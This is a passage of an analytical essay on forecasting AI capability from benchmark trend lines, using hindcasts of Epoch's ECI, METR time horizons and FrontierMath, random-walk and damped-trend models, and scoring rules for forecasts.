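Publishing the numbers lets other people redo the comparison at a different date. The Government Analysis Function's *Data visualisation* (2022), guidance for people who make charts in the British government, recommends a data download with every chart for similar reasons. Epoch's table also has a column headed "Beyond fitted range", which marks the dates outside the range used to fit each line. For reasoning models, it marks 31 of the 123 dates, all after 9 June 2026. For non-reasoning models, it marks 11 dates, all before GPT-4's release in March 2023, because Epoch extends that line backwards to the start of its chart.

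A yes-or-no column would have the same entry for 11 June 2026, two days after the last record, and 1 January 2027, almost seven months after it. Adding the time since the last observation would show the difference. To rank categories, the table could also give each line's height on the last date that all the fitted ranges share. In the example with A and B, that date is December 2025, and B's 14-point lead then is the most recent lead supported by observations for both.

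## Why a fitted trend is not yet a forecast

A forecast is a dated claim about a future observation, with a stated probability or range, that someone can later score. "The ECI rose by 14 points a year" is not a forecast, because it describes a period that has ended and later results can't prove it wrong. Epoch AI's extended line comes much closer. It gives an ECI of 165.29, with a 90% interval from 161.99 to 170.83, for a record-setting reasoning model released on 3 September 2026.

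Fitting a line to past scores checks only whether they lie close to it. A forecast also requires that whatever raised those scores keeps working at about the same strength, and that the benchmark can still show improvement. Future scores must also scatter around the line about as widely as past ones did, or the forecast interval will be too narrow or too wide.

### The same method, a year apart

One way to test how well a fitted line predicts future scores is to fit it only to scores up to an earlier date, then compare its extension with the scores that followed. Forecasters call this hindcasting.

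Suppose an analyst had done this in August 2025 with the six record-setting reasoning models up to GPT-5. The slope is 14.0 points a year, and these are the heights of the extended line on the release dates of the next seven records:

| Model | Released | Line from August 2025 | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 152.62 | 150.29 | −2.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 154.24 | 153.06 | −1.18 |
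| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.12 | 155.07 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 157.28 | 156.22 | −1.06 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.35 | 158.55 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 160.24 | 161.71 | +1.47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.05 | 162.48 | +0.43 |

A straight line through six data points predicted the record very well for ten months, missing by about 1 point on average. Predicting that the record would stay at GPT-5's 150 would have missed by 6.8 points on average. The test makes the line look slightly more accurate than it was, because it uses scores as Epoch estimated them in September 2026, and an analyst in August 2025 would have had slightly different ones.

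The same exercise can be done as of June 2024, just after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five models had set records since March 2023, starting with GPT-4. A line through their scores rises only 2.3 points a year and reaches 131.3 on the day GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 scored 150, almost 19 points higher and above the textbook 90% interval, which ended at about 137.

That line fit poorly, with an R-squared of 0.55, so a careful analyst might have distrusted it. But without GPT-4, the remaining four records lie almost perfectly on a line, with an R-squared of 0.998 and a slope of 11.5 points a year. Extended to GPT-5's release date, that line reaches 143.0, which is still 7 points too low. The close fit also makes the interval very narrow (141.5 to 144.4), so the forecast would have seemed more certain even though GPT-5's score fell outside the interval.

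### Will the causes of progress continue?

The lines from June 2024 failed largely because developers found a new way to improve their models. The first reasoning models came out that September, and nobody could have predicted their effect from the scores of earlier models. Epoch AI estimates that growth in METR's time horizons also became 40% faster in October 2024.

A trend can also slow if one of its causes stops. If training compute stopped growing, the reasoning-model slope would fall from 14.2 points a year to about 7.7, based on the split between compute and software that Ho and colleagues estimated.

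Automated research would instead make the slope steeper. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* relays METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. If methods improved 1.9 times as fast at every leading developer while compute kept growing at its old pace, the slope would be about 21 points a year. The recent scores probably already reflect some of this speed-up, so adding all of it to the current slope would count part of it twice. Still, 7.7 and 21 are both conceivable slopes for the next few years, and the standard error of 0.6 doesn't account for either possibility.

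Records also depend on what companies decide to release. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026, the Associated Press reported. Safety concerns also forced it to abandon the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The next model in that line, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

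GPT-6.1 Astra might have set a record in October, but we can't tell because it stayed inside the company and the public table includes only released models. A forecast about the best released model could therefore have a different outcome from a forecast about the best model in any laboratory, even for the same month. A trend line through public scores is evidence only about the best released model.

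One company's pause doesn't necessarily slow the frontier, though. While OpenAI held back, Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 soon afterwards, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. If every leading developer paused for two months and then resumed at the old pace, later scores would all arrive two months late. At 14.2 points a year, that would lower the line by 2.4 points.

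Governments can also affect the record. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, describes how the United States government, alerted to a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, forced Anthropic to make the model unavailable three days after its release. The model had been public long enough to enter Epoch's table. If the order had come before the release, GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71 would have remained the record all summer, and the fitted slope would have been 14.0 instead of 14.2. So a single missing release hardly changes the trend, but it can easily decide whether a forecast for a particular date comes true.

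### Will the benchmark show the improvement?

Checking a forecast also requires a test that can still measure the predicted score, and METR's tasks are already too short to measure the newest models precisely. A forecast of a 100-hour time horizon for 2027 could be correct without anyone being able to confirm it.

Benchmarks also change. In June 2026, the best closed model scored 60 points on Artificial Analysis's index. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place with 53 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The top score fell because Artificial Analysis had revised the index in between, not because models had become worse. On the new version, GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecast made in June that the top score would pass 62 by September would have failed because of this revision.

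The set-up of a test can matter even more than its version. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out what to do in unfamiliar environments, and it runs each model inside software called a harness. Live Science reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one. A forecast of a 90% score by the end of 2026 could therefore be judged right or wrong depending on the harness.

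Even a correct forecast of a score may not predict what people care about. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A rise of 14 points a year in the ECI isn't enough to predict when a model will meet that standard. That would require scores on such tasks over time, or evidence of how those scores change with the ECI.

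### Three extended lines and what happened

The ECI line has done best so far. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, and Epoch's early estimates put it at 166 or 167. Epoch had taken its data on 1 September, so the model did not affect the fit. The extended line gave 165.3, which was 0.7 to 1.7 points too low. A forecast of no change from Claude Fable 5's 162.48 would have been 3.5 to 4.5 points too low.

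This was a fairly easy test because the line extended only 86 days beyond its last observation. The interval was also 8.8 points wide, which is more than seven months of progress at the fitted slope.

Claude Fable 5.2 is harder to judge. By the middle of November it had set a record of 174, when the line was at about 168. The upper end of Epoch's interval was 173.7 on 5 November and 174.1 a week later, so the new score was at the edge. But Epoch had changed how it calculates the index by then, and GPT-6 Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169. If the change also raised Claude Fable 5.2's score by 3 points, its score on the old scale would be 171, about halfway between the line and the top of the interval. Epoch's line for 3 December is 168.8, below the November record on either scale.

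METR's long-run trend did much worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. At one doubling every 207 days, the horizon should have grown to

60 minutes × 2^(346/207) ≈ 191 minutes,

or 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is uncertain, since few of METR's tasks are that long, but the difference is nearly two doublings. At the old pace, a 12-hour horizon would have arrived in March 2027, 13 months later than it did.

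Kwa and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. The two ends imply horizons of 4.2 and 2.7 hours for February 2026, and the actual figure is far outside that range. The interval describes how well they knew the past slope, so it can't be used as a range for future horizons. They acknowledged this limit about their own extrapolation. Their central date for month-long tasks (167 working hours) was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Their chart of that interval omits future changes in the trend and doubts about how realistic the tasks are, which they considered the main sources of their uncertainty.

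One new measurement moved the projected date considerably. If AI's time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and kept doubling every 207 days, it would reach one month in about April 2028, about 15 months before the paper's central estimate.

The third trend line shows the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of problems. That score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026, or 4.3 percentage points a month. At that rate, it would have reached 97.6% in spring 2027. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

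Much of this miss may come from a change in the test. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the problem set with a corrected version. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Tier 4 scores of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 came out in April, when the record on the original problems was at most 48%. So the corrected problems, or different test settings, probably explain much of the jump from 48% to 75%.

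A straight line through only the later scores also fails. Scores rose 13 points in 47 days, from 75% in late April to 88% in early June, and extending that rate to 3 September gives an impossible 112%. The same calculation in log-odds gives 97.4%, almost exactly what GPT-6 Astra scored. That agreement is weak evidence because it rests on two points, and because near the ceiling nearly any fast improvement in log-odds produces a score in the high nineties.

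The METR and FrontierMath trend lines were both too low, and the ECI line was slightly low. These three results count as roughly one piece of evidence, because they all come from the same year and a half and reflect the same advances in training. They don't establish that AI trend lines should always be adjusted upward.

### Errors that add up

The prediction interval for a straight line assumes that each model's deviation from the line is temporary. If one record score is 2 points above the line, the forecast for the next record is still on the line. METR's experience suggests that a jump may instead persist, with later progress building on it.

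A random walk with drift describes this second case. In each period the score rises by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock ε:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + ε(t + 1).

Nothing pulls the score back to an earlier path, so a shock of 2 points raises every later score by 2 points. The natural forecast for h periods ahead therefore starts from the latest score rather than from a fitted line:

ŷ(t + h) = y(t) + μ̂ · h.

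The drift estimate μ̂ is the average of the past changes, which equals the average rate of change between the first and last scores. This is the right estimate for a random walk, because the scores in between add no information about the drift, but not for a straight line with temporary noise.

The errors grow in two ways. Over h periods, h new shocks accumulate. If each has a variance of σ² and they are independent, their sum has a variance of hσ². The drift is also uncertain. An average of m past changes has a variance of σ²/m, and the forecast multiplies the drift by h, which turns this into h²σ²/m. The total is

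variance of the error = σ² · (h + h²/m).

The typical error grows with the square root of h at short distances, where the first term dominates, and in proportion to h further out, where the second term dominates. A straight line's interval also eventually widens in proportion to h, but the line has no accumulating shocks, and its slope usually looks much more certain than a drift estimated from the same data.

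If we measure h and m in years and scale each shock to the time between releases, the 13 record-setting reasoning models have a drift of 14.9 points a year and a one-year σ of 4.6 points.

| Date | Straight line, 90% interval | Random walk with drift, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 170.0 ± 2.6 | 170.9 ± 7.1 |
| 1 January 2030 | 212.5 ± 5.3 | 215.5 ± 27 |

The central values are close, but by 2030 the random walk's interval is five times as wide as the straight line's. It runs from about 188 to 243, compared with 207 to 218 for the straight line.

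The random walk's intervals for the ECI are probably too wide for the next few months, for two reasons. If the scores were a pure random walk, neighbouring residuals around the fitted line should be similar, and the Durbin–Watson statistic of 1.9 gives little sign of that. Measurement error also inflates σ. The 2.43-point rise from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3 took only 16 days and supplies almost a third of the estimated variance, though part of that rise may be noise in the two scores. For 2030, the random walk's intervals seem more sensible than a margin of 5 points, since the index's pace changed substantially within the past three years.

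The starting point also matters for METR's trend. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a 207-day doubling time gives 4.9 hours for the release of Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 3.2 hours when starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 4.9-hour estimate is closer, but still less than half of what METR measured. Restarting from the latest score corrects for a jump that has already happened, but it can't correct for a faster pace afterwards.

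### Tests on older technologies

AI benchmarks are too young to show which kind of interval works over many years, but other technologies have longer records. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) started from a general version of Moore's law, in which each technology's cost falls by its own constant percentage every year. They modelled the logarithm of cost for 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, allowing neighbouring shocks to be correlated.

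They then tested the model by hindcasting. They picked many past dates, forecast later costs from each one using only the data up to then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They had also derived a formula for how large the errors should be, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. When they divided the actual errors by the expected size, the results for different technologies and forecast distances followed approximately the same distribution.

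Forecast errors pooled across dozens of technologies show how often a forecast of this kind misses, and by how much. A forecaster can use them to put a range around a forecast for a new technology, and have some reason to trust that range, because its width isn't based on just one technology's short history.

The follow-up study *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows what the formula implies in practice. Its forecasts each used only five past changes (m = 5). Without correlated shocks, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated σ², is

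(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (h + h²/m).

With m = 5, the first factor is 2. The formula includes it because five changes give only a rough estimate of σ, and an underestimate of σ makes the errors look large by comparison. The result is 2.4 one year ahead and 20 five years ahead, so the typical error is almost three times as large at five years.

The same study compared Moore's law with Wright's law, in which cost depends on how many units manufacturers have produced so far. Using Wright's law resembles adding training compute to a regression on time, since both use a possible cause of progress instead of relying on the date alone. Wright's law forecast only slightly better than Moore's law, and in the vast majority of cases their forecasts were off in the same direction and by a similar amount.

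*Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier comparison with a similar result. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the error in the logarithm grew linearly with the length of the forecast, so that error was more than twice as large for a ten-year forecast as for a five-year one.

Applying the numbers from these studies to AI would be risky. A dollar means much the same throughout a cost series, but the meaning of a point on a capability index depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Many of the technologies also have decades of data, compared with 21 months for the reasoning-model line. AI forecasters can still use the studies' method, which is to make forecasts from many past dates and use their errors to set the width of the next interval.

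### Trends that flatten

A forecaster who expects progress to slow down, but doesn't know when, can use a damped trend. Gardner and McKenzie introduced the method in 1985 for business and economic series, where straight-line extensions often overshot at long distances. It reduces the expected gain by a constant factor φ, between 0 and 1, in every period:

ŷ(t + h) = ℓ + b · (φ + φ² + … + φʰ),

where ℓ is the current level and b the current gain per period. With φ = 1 this is the ordinary straight line. With any smaller value the total future gain can never exceed b · φ/(1 − φ).

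The ECI's trend is 14.2 points a year, or 1.18 points a month. With a φ of 0.95, the damped trend rises 3.2 points in three months, compared with 3.6 for the straight line. After a year it has risen 10.3 points instead of 14.2, and it eventually levels off 22.5 points above today. Damping hardly changes short-range forecasts but lowers long-range ones a lot, where a straight line has the least support.

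Damping would have made forecasts of recent AI progress less accurate. With the same φ, a damped trend through the six reasoning-model records up to August 2025 gives 159.2 for Claude Fable 5's release date, which is 3.3 points too low. The straight line was 0.4 points too low. The METR and FrontierMath forecasts were too low even without damping.

Damping can still make sense for 2030, because spending on training can't keep multiplying indefinitely. A damped trend expresses this simply, without naming the year in which growth slows. Forecasters who use one should choose φ from hindcasts or from an argument about spending, and should say which, because adjusting φ can produce almost any figure for 2030.

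### Why keep the line?

An alternative is to ask experts, who know about planned data centres, training methods and products that no past score reflects. They could have taken OpenAI's pause into account as soon as they heard of it.

Their record on AI is not obviously better. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels of AI experts and of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. In 2026 it said recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The METR and FrontierMath lines erred in the same direction. Perhaps the experts and the lines both relied too much on how fast AI had improved in the past.

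Many expert forecasts are also hard to score. In another 2026 survey by the institute, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, under a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100. Nobody will be able to grade that answer for a long time. According to *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* by fasterplease, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts a 60% chance on an AI system being capable, by the end of 2028, of creating its own successor with no human involvement. His forecast has a date and a probability, which most trend lines lack, but people could easily disagree in 2029 about whether a system was "capable" of something it had not done.

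A trend line is valuable because anyone with the same data and the same rule for choosing models gets the same predicted score, and can check it when the forecast date arrives. Anyone who expects a different score can be asked why progress will speed up or slow down. The line can also serve as a baseline for judging other methods, since an expert panel that can't beat it over a series of forecasts isn't adding much, however well informed its members are.

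The hindcasts support using the line in this way, at least over short distances. Even in the one from June 2024, just before the pace changed, both versions of the line came closer to GPT-5's score of 150 than an assumption of no progress would have. That assumption would have predicted a repeat of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, which was 20 points short, compared with 19 points for the worse line and 7 for the better one.

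### Turning a line into a forecast

Epoch's table gives an interval of 166.2 to 176.4 for 1 January 2027. As a forecast, this might read: "If a model sets a new ECI record around 1 January 2027, there is a 90% chance that it will score between 166 and 176 by the method Epoch used on 1 September 2026. This assumes that the pace since September 2024 continues and that leading developers keep releasing their best models."

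A forecast should state its assumptions so that readers know when to abandon it. If several developers stopped training, or if compute stopped growing, readers would know before January that the number no longer applied. If they watched only the scores, they would notice a change later. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but they simulated a single abrupt change and note that real accelerations might be more gradual.

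The forecast range should allow for the chance that the trend will change. Epoch's data show one clear bend in the four years from December 2021 to December 2025. If bends occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one after June 2026 is 13% by January 2027 and 59% by January 2030. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single bend, but it suggests that forecasters can mostly rely on the current slope when setting a range for early 2027, though not for 2030.

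The rule for deciding a forecast's outcome should name the version of the benchmark, the test settings, the source of the score and what happens if nobody publishes one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. But IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI's model was scored on all 122 tasks and Anthropic's on only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that involved a fallback model. Anyone betting on which model would lead would want to agree beforehand whether such tasks count.

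The last thing a forecast needs is a record of how its method has done before. For a yes-or-no claim, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Clark's 60% will earn 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower is better. For an interval, one can use its width plus a penalty for missing:

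score = (U − L) + (2/α) · (distance outside the interval),

where L and U are the lower and upper ends and α is the stated chance of a miss. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so every point outside costs as much as 20 points of extra width. This discourages both vague forecasts and overconfident ones. Epoch's interval for 3 September contained GPT-6 Astra's score, so its score is simply its width, 8.8. The textbook interval for the same day, from 162.9 to 167.7, contained it as well and earned a better 4.9. In November the order would be reversed. With Claude Fable 5.2 at 171 on the old scale, the textbook interval would end about half a point too low and score about 14, compared with 9.6 for Epoch's.

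Two forecasts aren't enough to choose between the methods. If a forecaster's "90%" intervals contain only 70% of outcomes, the first five intervals will still all contain the outcome about one time in six. At least 18 successes in twenty forecasts would be fairly convincing, since a method with 70% coverage does that well less than 4% of the time. Collecting twenty forecasts would take five years at one ECI forecast a quarter. Hindcasts can supply a record sooner, as they did for Farmer and Lafond, as long as each one uses only the scores and the version of the index available on its date.
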